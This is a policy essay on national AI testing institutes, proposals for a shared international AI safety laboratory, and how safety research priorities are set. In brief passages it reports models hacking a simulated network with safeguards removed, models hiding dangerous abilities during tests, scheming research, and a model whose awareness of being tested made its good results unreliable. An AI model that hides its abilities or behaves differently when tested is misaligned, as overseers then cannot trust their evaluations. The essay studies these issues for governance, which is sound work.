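On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed the hardest cyberattack test it had designed. The test, "Zero Energy", simulates the computer network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve it without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both models did original, experimental security research during the test, which the institute had not seen a model do before.

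The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, so the result doesn't show that either model could break into a well-defended company, or that an ordinary customer could get it to try. The institute nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable as a claim about the models' skill, because a model that passes one test might also have passed a harder one. So far the institute has published results for only one company's models, though it plans to test others.

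Few organisations outside government could have run this experiment, because it needed people who know how real attackers work, time to build a convincing network, and a developer willing to supply its model with the safeguards off. But the institute's staff spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and a model solved it the first time they used it. At the pace national institutes measured early in 2026, the length of hacking task that models can finish doubles in slightly under five months, so an institute that starts building a test to match today's best model will probably finish it too late.

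### The American centre

The United States also announced its institute in November 2023 and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency of the Commerce Department. Araujo and colleagues found that it had about a dozen staff in 2024. Its $10 million budget was roughly a ninth of what the British institute now spends in a year. The institute could draw on its parent agency's long experience of writing technical standards, but a dozen people can't test many models in depth.

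Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, and in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave the institute its present name. Lutnick made it the main point of contact for companies that want the government to test their models. He also directed it to focus on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome to American companies. That September, it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind leading American ones in performance and security. Other governments have some reason to check the institute's comparisons, even if its technical work is excellent, because it is also responsible for defending American commercial interests.

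In May 2026 the US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had updated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. In June Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary process" in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before wider release. The order ruled out a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

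In August, officials met technology companies to settle the details of a security review. The review would cover only closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). This limit is hard to justify on safety grounds. Testing before release matters more for open models, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas a developer can still repair or withdraw a closed model.

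The centre has no power to hold a model back, but other officials found ways to do so in 2026. In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive, and the company revoked access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The administration then asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By July the White House was deciding which organisations could join the companies' early-access programmes, according to CNBC's sources, cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary.

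### The block on British testing

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

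On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American authorities had reviewed them (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

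The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). This makes some sense, because if a new model can find weaknesses in government networks, officials will want to repair them before anyone else has the model. But this reason supports a short delay better than an open-ended one, and a foreign institute that looks for the same weaknesses could help with the repairs.

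These reports describe a request rather than a legal order, but the companies had good reason to comply because the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic three months earlier.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked. His explanation does not show why the Americans accepted the British case, though it may show how the British made it.

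Narayan named one of the models under test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. This alone is weak evidence about the reversal, because the September request reportedly went to OpenAI and Anthropic. The December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence that OpenAI, at least, is still supplying its newer models.

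Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted about 40 days counting from the model's launch, and longer if Anthropic didn't hand it over in October. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything else.

The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing a new closed model therefore gives a government about that long to prepare before anyone can download an open model with similar hacking ability. Even a 40-day delay would use up between a fifth and a third of that time.

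The voluntary agreements between the institute and the companies had worked well for almost three years. They failed when the government of the companies' home country asked the companies to stop. Narayan seems to have understood this. When asked how long the new arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

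### The international network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments with AI safety institutes agreed to form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November with the United States as chair. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a founding member. A Chinese AI Safety Network existed, but Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement in it.

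The members' main technical work has been joint testing, in which several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results. Any difference in their scores must come from how they set up the test, graded the answers or translated the questions. The first exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented facts and performance in different languages. The second tested models from Mistral and Google in ten languages, including Japanese and Kiswahili. In 2025 the members began testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking ability.

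Joint testing is useful because a government can't rely on another country's test result without knowing how much of it comes from the method. But the first two exercises used models that anyone could download. Testing such models doesn't require the developer's permission, but it can't warn anyone of a danger before release. The network also gave Britain no right of access to American models in September 2026, although both countries were founding members.

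In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name omits "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names. It also describes the joint tests more accurately, since they are mainly about how to measure AI systems.

Burnham wants the British institute to do more abroad. He has offered its expertise to other countries, and the institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

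### Choices in designing an institute

A government must first choose whether its institute will get access to models through voluntary agreements or by law. With agreements, the institute can start work quickly. Developers may also be franker with testers who can't punish them, and may offer help that would be hard to write into a statute, such as an engineer who can explain a strange result. The drawback is that the institute can lose access to models, and so its most important activity, without anyone breaking a rule. The EU's AI Act avoids this by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses.

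A similar British law would give a company grounds to refuse a request from the US government. It would help much less against an American export ban, and a developer might respond to the law by delaying product launches in Britain, which is a far smaller market than the EU. Still, a legal minimum with voluntary agreements for deeper work seems better than relying on goodwill alone.

A government must also decide how close to ministers the institute should be. One argument for keeping it inside government is that ministers may respond faster to its warnings. On 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and might not be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The next day, Burnham quoted its warnings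 to a parliamentary committee and had the letter published. An outside body might have waited weeks for such a response. Staff inside government can also work more easily with intelligence agencies on secret material.

But it was Burnham who asked for the letter to be published, and another prime minister might have kept it private. He has also made the institute part of his foreign policy, so a report that angered Washington or a large developer could be awkward for him. An arm's-length body with its own statute and a director on a fixed term would be better protected, and a minister couldn't change its focus in a speech. But it would probably lose some influence and some access to secrets. A less drastic remedy would be to leave the institute where it is and give it a legal right to publish its findings, except for information that would help an attacker.

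The best argument for focusing an institute's remit on security is that skilled staff are scarce. Araujo and colleagues note that existing agencies are better placed to handle AI's effects on their own sectors, but few of them can test whether a frontier model would help someone make biological weapons. However, a serious risk may not look like a security problem at first. Chatbots that sway voters, or that millions of people depend on emotionally, could do great damage without any attacker.

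Cavanaugh and Camilleri want a wider remit for a different reason. They suggest that the institute help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, partly through Inspect, the institute's free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. That could spread good methods quickly and make the institute less dependent on early access to models. It would also give the institute a stake in the success of firms whose work it should judge critically, so a separate body should certify them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose the UK Accreditation Service.

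The last choice is how to divide the staff's time between testing and more basic research. The case for testing is stronger at an institute with early access to models, because universities can do much of the basic research but usually can't get unreleased models. Yet a test can expose a danger without showing how to remove it, and the institute expressed doubt about the existing remedies in its own letter. It has partly addressed this by paying outsiders to look for new ones through several grant programmes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise it not to become a research funder, because that would overstretch its technical staff. Some research is also hard to outsource. The people who watched a model finish five months of their work in five hours are probably best placed to work out how to build tests that last longer.

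## A shared international laboratory for AI safety

National AI safety institutes compare their test methods, but each hires its own staff, buys its own computing and negotiates its own access to models. Several governments could instead jointly fund one research centre. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the idea of a CERN for AI to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted ambitious basic research with results shared worldwide. In July 2024 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does, according to TNW (2024). RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts of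 a CERN for AI and finds no consistent view of its form, function or purpose.

### One name, three projects

Most of the proposals are for shared computing, joint development of advanced AI, or a laboratory that works only on safety.

With shared computing, governments provide very large computers and let researchers use them for any major AI project. This would help university safety researchers who can't afford chips, but it would help capabilities researchers just as much.

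With joint development, countries build advanced AI together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends this to a group of countries it calls "bridge powers", partly to preserve their sovereignty. It argues that these countries could become trusted suppliers of reliable AI to industries that won't use a tool they can't control. A much more radical plan from 2023, the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), would create the world's only facility for advanced AI. According to TIME's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, it would be illegal for anyone else to do such high-risk research.

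A safety laboratory would study how AI systems behave and how to control them, without trying to sell the best model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls such a laboratory a "CERN for AI Safety" and treats its output as a public good.

The public-good argument supports the safety laboratory most directly, since companies already have good reasons to pay for work on capabilities. Joint development would add another frontier developer to the race, with many of the same pressures to release models quickly. MAGIC would avoid this, but only if the United States and China banned their leading AI companies' main business.

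### What carries over from CERN

Twelve states founded CERN by treaty. CERN says it now has 24 member states, and a council of national delegates governs it. The members contribute to a common budget, share accelerators that few countries could afford alone, and publish the results openly.

The treaty and the contributions would carry over fairly easily. A treaty would also stop one government from cancelling the laboratory's programme by itself, the sort of decision that ended hopes of a second Alignment Project round in 2026.

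The comparison with physics is weaker for equipment. Physicists can use an accelerator for decades, but AI chips fall behind within a few years, so members would have to keep buying new ones. The most capable AI models also belong to companies, so the laboratory would need permission to study them, whereas physicists need no one's permission to study protons. Without that permission, the laboratory could own a powerful computer and have no up-to-date models to examine.

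A shared AI safety laboratory could adopt CERN's practice of open publication only in part. A better method for detecting deception should reach every developer, but a new way round a model's safeguards could help an attacker before anyone has fixed the weakness. *CERN for AI*, by the Belgian think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), formerly the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), therefore recommends several levels of security instead of full openness. The laboratory would feel less like CERN, because staff would be vetted and some visiting scientists couldn't enter certain rooms.

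An AI laboratory modelled on CERN may not be neutral either. CERN's founders put it in Switzerland so that it would be neutral and open to scientists from abroad. When Swiss journalists asked whether their country could join the European Union's version, a Commission spokeswoman replied that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*.

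### The AI Safety Project

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known outline of a safety laboratory. The laboratory, called the "AI Safety Project", is one of four possible institutions the paper describes. It would have large amounts of computing power, its own engineers, and access to models under agreements with leading developers. It would recruit experts in AI and other fields to work out how to make advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse.

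Ho and colleagues expect the project's scale to bring three benefits. Its prestige and equipment could attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else. Researchers in one community would share findings faster, and good leaders could direct them towards the most important questions. The project could start with the governments and companies most worried about the risks, such as those in Britain and the United States, and admit more countries later so that its results would gain recognition worldwide.

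They also identify two obstacles. The project might take safety researchers away from the companies where they can watch models being made. And anyone with enough access to study a model might copy it, imitate it by collecting its outputs, or learn how to build another. A developer would risk its most valuable asset, and the knowledge could spread to people who would misuse it.

The proposed remedies are sensible but would reduce the laboratory's benefits. Part-time appointments would let company researchers join without leaving their jobs, but they would be less independent. Restricting membership and compartmentalising information would protect secrets, but also slow the exchange of ideas and exclude countries whose trust the project will eventually need.

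Much of the laboratory's work could avoid the access problem. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can develop tests through ordinary access to a model, and that those who study its internal workings need the model itself but perhaps not the newest one. This argument has become stronger since 2023, because the best open models now trail closed ones by only months in hacking ability, and a laboratory could study their internal workings without anyone's permission. It still couldn't see how a company had trained its latest system, or find a danger that appeared first in that system.

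Ho and colleagues leave open whether the project would be the most effective way to make technical progress, and they don't conclude that governments should build it.

### Sentinel and a European plan

In 2023, the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel. Britain would start it alone and invite allies to join. CFG has developed a far larger plan for Europe, first in ICFG's *CERN for AI* and then in CFG's *Building CERN for AI*.

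| | Sentinel | CFG's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test, understand and control advanced AI, and later guide an international regulator | Make AI trustworthy, through several competing lines of research |
| Budget | No fixed sum; the benchmark is Google DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year | €30–35 billion over three years |
| Members | Britain first, then any allies that wish to join | EU and neighbouring EEA states, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada |
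| Governance | A technical leader with freedoms like those of the research agency ARIA | Member countries keep ultimate control; expert boards advise |
| Access rules | Companies pledge to share code and model details, or the law makes them | Tiered membership to protect sensitive technology |

Three years at Sentinel's benchmark would cost roughly a tenth of the European plan. Most of the difference is probably computing. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", on no more than five linked campuses. With that much hardware it could train its own large models and wouldn't depend on a developer's goodwill. In three years the laboratory would spend about twice the cost of the next collider that CERN hopes to build, which CERN's brochure puts at about 15 billion Swiss francs, including a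 91-kilometre tunnel.

Sentinel's designers proposed a cleverer way to get access, in which participating governments would refuse to buy any model above a certain level of ability until it had undergone Sentinel's tests. Governments are large customers, so this might persuade companies to cooperate without a new regulator. It would work better for testing finished models than for research during training, when the model is not yet for sale.

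Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest existing equivalent to Sentinel, but its annual budget is roughly a fifteenth of the benchmark. The Tony Blair Institute warned that having no such laboratory would be better than funding one too small to matter globally. The AI Security Institute's record of testing suggests that this warning was too strong, though it hasn't tried to do everything Sentinel would.

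### Does the argument for pooling hold?

The argument for a shared safety laboratory has four premises:

1. Research on the safety of frontier models needs computing and staff on a scale that few public institutions can afford.
2. One pooled laboratory would use those resources better than many small ones.
3. States will pay for it and share the results.
4. Developers will let it study their models.

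The scale that safety research needs depends on the question. Anthropic's automated researchers needed only small open models and a single chip for each test. Studying how deception develops while a company trains a frontier model takes much more computing. At the rate Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, the entire European budget would last about a year. A safety laboratory wouldn't need to spend at that rate, because Anthropic also serves customers and uses most of its research computing for other work.

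Pooling chips matters most when an experiment needs thousands of them at once. Suppose seven countries have 11,400 chips between them. If each country keeps an equal share at home, no team can run an experiment on more than about 1,600. If they put all the chips in one place, researchers from every country can take turns using the whole machine. The researchers could share this computer while still working for seven different institutions. CERN works in much this way, and universities around the world employ many of its users. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, concludes that an international body suits research on AI risk better than a national one. That may be right about funding and legitimacy, but it doesn't settle whether all the researchers should have the same employer.

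States outside Europe seem reluctant to pay and share. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two countries agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. It will probably produce a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two countries to discuss technological cooperation, and President Trump has said he doesn't want to share America's lead.

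Even close allies have struggled to maintain research agreements. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the United States, from September 2025, planned joint research programmes and shared computing time, mostly for AI in science. The White House suspended the deal that December because it wanted progress in trade talks, where its complaints included British food rules (SITA's *Washington pozastavil implementáciu technologickej dohody s Britániou*). A laboratory that relied on such an agreement could lose access to its computers because of a trade dispute unrelated to its research.

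Countries could also read a safety laboratory's published findings without helping to pay for them. Ho and colleagues suggest publishing what matters for safety and licensing commercially valuable inventions to members at a low price. These licences would give countries a reason to join, but also a reason to press the laboratory for inventions they can sell. The laboratory could then drift into capabilities research by trying to please its funders.

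Access to models is the weakest part of the argument. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit, and an international laboratory would employ many of them. Britain regained early access for its own institute in October, but it is a single trusted ally with a long record of testing. Even METR's embedded team at Anthropic can't see the architecture of the models. A laboratory with staff from twenty countries would be asking for more access than that team has, and would have more people who might leak what they saw.

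In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage supports a CERN for AI but says it has a low "policy readiness level" because it lacks a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries. CFG has since supplied much of the detail for Europe, but the problem of American developers' incentives remains unsolved. A European laboratory could avoid that problem only by spending tens of billions of euros on its own models.

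### People, secrets and mistakes

A shared laboratory could reduce safety work inside companies by hiring their researchers and by giving managers an excuse to spend less, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns. Researchers are willing to move. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, investors put $23 billion into 29 new private AI laboratories over two years, and one of them, Safe Superintelligence, has raised a reported $8 billion. A public laboratory would struggle to outbid those investors, so it would probably draw more people from universities than from frontier developers. Companies would then lose fewer researchers, but the laboratory would have fewer staff who know how companies train their models.

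Of the three versions, joint development carries the greatest risk of spreading dangerous knowledge, because a system powerful enough to defend the members' networks could also attack other networks. A safety laboratory could keep its own models smaller and withhold the details of attacks, but it would still attract spies because it would collect weaknesses found in several companies' products. Keeping everything in one building makes it easier to guard, but it also makes a successful theft much more damaging.

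A single laboratory can also be wrong on a large scale. ARIA could drop part of its plan when that part went out of date, but a laboratory with a thousand staff and a treaty would find that much harder. The European Commission took a similar risk in June 2026 when it gave one consortium, EUROPA, up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year to build an open language model. AI Central notes in *Sovereign Compute* that there is no fallback if the consortium fails. CERN reduces the risk of error by having separate teams run rival detectors, ATLAS and CMS, on the same accelerator, so that each can check the other's discoveries. A safety laboratory could do the same by giving two teams the same model and forbidding them to share findings until both had finished.

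A shared laboratory would also be slow to set up. According to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*, CERN's founders took almost four and a half years to get from the first proposal, in December 1949, to a fully ratified convention. At the pace measured early in 2026, the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete would double about eleven times in that period. The trend may not last that long, but a research agenda agreed at the start would be badly out of date by the end.

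Sentinel avoids most of the delay by starting in one country. CFG would use Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU set up joint research bodies without a new treaty. Both approaches are better than waiting for a worldwide agreement, but neither brings in the countries where most frontier models are made.

### One laboratory or a network

Governments could also link existing laboratories. The European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a distributed institute that would give academics computing power and data for AI in science. Critics called the proposal too narrow, too spread out and vague about its budget, according to Science|Business. The Commission nevertheless chose a network when it launched RAISE, its institute for AI in science, in November 2025. RAISE has €107 million to connect research teams, computers and data across Europe,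 according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*.

A network can start quickly because the buildings and staff already exist. Researchers don't have to move, several approaches can continue side by side, and every country can show its taxpayers something at home. The main danger is that governments, wanting something to show, may divide the money by nationality until no team has enough. A developer would also have to trust the security of every site that received its model, and would probably refuse to share it if even one site was poorly secured.

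CFG's *The RAISE trilemma* recommends a compromise, with a central hub for basic AI research and a network of programmes around it. For safety research, the hub could be smaller than CFG suggests. It would need a large computer, a secure place to examine companies' models, and engineers to help visitors use both. Independent teams could then bring their own questions and stay employed by their home institutions. This would provide most of the benefit of pooling resources while still allowing researchers to disagree, and it would give a developer one site to inspect instead of twenty. The existing network of state institutes could supply some of the visitors, but it has no shared computer.

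### What exists in late 2026

Governments have put far more money into shared computing than into either of the other versions, and almost all of the new international effort is European.

| Project | Resources | Position in late 2026 | Closest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories | Up to €10bn public, at least €20bn private hoped for | Bids due in November; first sites planned for 2028 | Shared computing |
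| LUMI-AI supercomputer, Finland | €387.8m contract | Due in the second half of 2027 | Shared computing |
| EUROPA language model | Up to 2.5% of shared EU capacity for a year | Consortium chosen in June | Joint development |
| RAISE | €107m | Launched in 2025 | Network for AI in science |
| European Future AI Initiative | Over €1bn, partly in kind | Announced on 2 December | Joint research laboratory |

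The gigafactories are for businesses, universities and public authorities (ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*). Each should have well over 100,000 advanced chips (IBTimes UK's *EU Opens Bids for Seven AI Super-Hubs*), so even one would be large enough for serious safety experiments if researchers could reserve enough of it. Large American technology companies plan to spend about twenty times the programme's total on data centres in 2026 alone (The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*). LUMI-AI will be much smaller than the gigafactories, but it has a signed contract (Lilly 2026, *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*).

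CERN has started working with the French company Mistral, but on an AI model of particle collisions rather than on AI safety (CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*). LawZero works on safety, but no group of states owns it.

The European Future AI Initiative comes closest to what supporters of a shared laboratory have imagined. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched it in Paris with the European Commission's support. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a nonprofit laboratory that will hire researchers, choose projects and divide computing time among them. A consortium of states will own it, and other countries can join.

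The headline sum of over €1 billion is less firm than it sounds. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help, but no one has said how much of each. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours of chip time a year, enough to keep about 11,400 chips running continuously. That is a small fraction of the hardware in CFG's plan, and the states haven't said whether researchers could use the chips all together.

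It has also been slow to start. CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* describes a similar project by France, Germany and the Commission, due to launch in the first quarter of 2026. This was probably the same project under an earlier name, and if so, it was about nine months late before it had hired anyone.

More importantly, the initiative isn't a safety laboratory. Its announced subjects are AI models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific discovery, and its founders hope some results will lead to new companies. Von der Leyen told the Paris summit that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous (Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026)). Seven governments have shown that they will pool resources for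 AI research when they fear being left behind. The founders have yet to appoint the initiative's leaders, who will set the first research programmes and could still reserve some computing time for safety before work begins in 2027.

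## Who should set research priorities

Whoever leads the European Future AI Initiative will have to start by deciding which research questions get money, people and computing time first.

Arguments about priorities usually mix up three questions: which harms matter most, which research is most likely to reduce them, and who is entitled to decide. AI-generated sexual images of children show why it helps to separate these questions. Almost everyone would list this harm as a priority, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes the science of preventing it as comparatively mature. The main obstacles are a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and safeguards that are easy to remove from a model. A funder concerned only with this harm might therefore do more good by getting companies to adopt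 existing filters than by paying for new research. Whether a company, a ministry or a victims' group should control the money is a separate question.

### Five groups with a claim to decide

Developers know the most about how current models fail. For example, they increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems internally, and outsiders can hardly tell which of those arrangements are fragile.

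A company that picks its own safety questions can avoid the ones with embarrassing answers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who described policy, communications and legal staff searching drafts for unflattering implications. The reviews affected which projects people were willing to start, because nobody wanted to spend months on a paper the company might block.

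A developer may even benefit from not knowing everything its model can do. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company may want its model to look less capable than it is to meet regulatory standards. Such a company would have little reason to pay for research into abilities that models hide during tests, although Anthropic has done some of this research. De and colleagues (2026), who analysed how AI companies talk about safety, go further and argue that companies with enough resources can turn safety from a shared obligation into a way of steering public opinion and regulation.

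Philanthropic funders can move quickly and back ideas that a committee would never approve. In spring 2025 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, sought proposals in 21 research areas and planned to spend $40 million on them, according to O'Brien and colleagues. One of the areas was whether models can hide dangerous behaviour, a question a developer might neglect. But nobody outside the foundation can overrule its choice of areas. Because the field has so few large donors, a researcher who thinks the list is wrong has few other places to apply.

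Governments have a mandate that foundations lack, since voters can remove them and parliaments can question their spending. But governments also put their own citizens and industries first. The American commerce secretary told the American AI institute to resist foreign rules that burdened American companies, a priority that researchers elsewhere would have been unlikely to choose. Elections can also change the agenda. Britain's institute studied social bias under one prime minister, but ministers under the next said it would not focus on bias.

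Researchers are the best judges of which problems can be solved, but they may overrate the methods they already use. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular parts of its internal workings, may be an example. It became very popular with young safety researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called it "misguided" and blamed its popularity on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, Transformer reports. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, attributed it instead to students needing advisers, funders needing someone to fund, and free pizza. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its interpretability work. But the specialists O'Brien and colleagues surveyed ranked testing and using interpretability methods among the 15 most promising areas, so experts disagree about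 whether the boom was a mistake.

The people affected by AI have the strongest democratic claim to set research priorities, and they may know about harms that researchers haven't noticed. In a workshop report, Stanford Ethics in Society called community advocacy groups a notable omission from much work on AI safety. But the public is also the hardest group to consult. Members of a representative panel need time, pay and a good briefing, and they may disagree as much as the experts do. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford suggested at the workshop that developers would first have to be more open about how they build models. Otherwise, it is hard to tell at which stage public advice would make a difference.

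### A small, connected community

Some critics think a small group settled the field's priorities long before most others with a claim to set them had a say. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) make this argument in the most detail in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They contend that a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, has formed around three overlapping sets of ideas: effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future) and the study of threats to humanity's existence.

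The research is a qualitative study of four places where the community does its work:

- web forums and career advice, which bring people in
- forecasts about future AI
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. They imagine an American computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and online forums, and decides to work on the dangers of AI. She takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. Thousands of decisions like hers could spread one set of priorities through companies, universities and government without anybody imposing it.

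The study gives a convincing account of how the ideas spread, but it is less convincing on how much of the field they control. Ahmed said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the team started by looking at the FTX Future Fund, whose money came from a prominent effective altruist. Starting there will turn up many effective altruists, but may miss safety researchers who entered the field another way. The study also doesn't show which questions researchers would have chosen if the money had come from somewhere else.

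Transformer, which is closer to the field, describes a similar problem. Funders and researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, friends and partners. To join the Alignment Forum, a website where many researchers publish, newcomers have to win the trust of existing members, and a professional job in alignment is not enough. Researchers in older branches of computer science complain that people in this community reinvent methods they could have looked up. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor. This is a conflict of interest, but it also shows that the donor will pay for a publication that criticises it.

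A team of researchers quoted in Transformer warned that people who sincerely fear rogue AI may read too much into a model's behaviour, especially when a small set of overlapping authors writes most of the papers. The team compared studies of scheming AI to experiments from about 50 years ago that claimed to teach apes language. They wanted more rigorous research on scheming, rather than less of it.

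Defenders of the early funders can reply, with good evidence, that those funders backed questions everyone else ignored. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics saw alignment as "very fringe". American federal agencies still have limited interest in funding it. If donors in the early 2010s had waited for broad agreement, they would have funded almost nothing.

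However, this justifies their early grants better than their recent ones. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, recommends problems that are important, tractable and neglected. Ahmed told Overthink that the danger of human extinction from AI is no longer neglected, and donors have greatly increased their giving since then. She wants leading figures in the field to say publicly what the world would lose if they are wrong. Their answer would have to include careers and policymakers' time as well as money.

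The community may also be less uniform than the critique implies. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 experts, found them more divided than outsiders might assume. Ahmed herself said the community was very divided about regulation and that many of her interviewees didn't call themselves effective altruists.

An idea isn't false just because its supporters all know one another. By 2026 the Singapore contributors were describing behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge for safety testing. Apollo Research, for example, found that a recent Claude model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that its good results weren't reliable evidence of alignment. Apollo and several of the Singapore contributors, including the donor Jaan Tallinn, belong to the same community, so this isn't fully independent support for that community's fears. But it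 is evidence about a real model, and critics can check it regardless of who paid for it.

### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Many critics would prefer to fund research on harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software or wrongful arrests based on face recognition. People often describe this as a conflict between two camps, AI ethics and AI safety. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) trace how media coverage, open letters and social media made the apparent conflict more prominent.

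Treating the conflict as a dispute about allocation makes progress easier. Someone can believe that both kinds of harm are serious and still have to decide where the next $5 million should go. Suppose one project would certainly prevent $20 million of present harm, and another would make a $100 billion disaster less likely. If the second project lowers the probability of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth $100 million and is easily the better choice. If it lowers the probability by only 0.001 points, it is worth $1 million, and the first project should be funded instead. These numbers are invented, but reasonable people do disagree about such probabilities by a factor of 100 or more.

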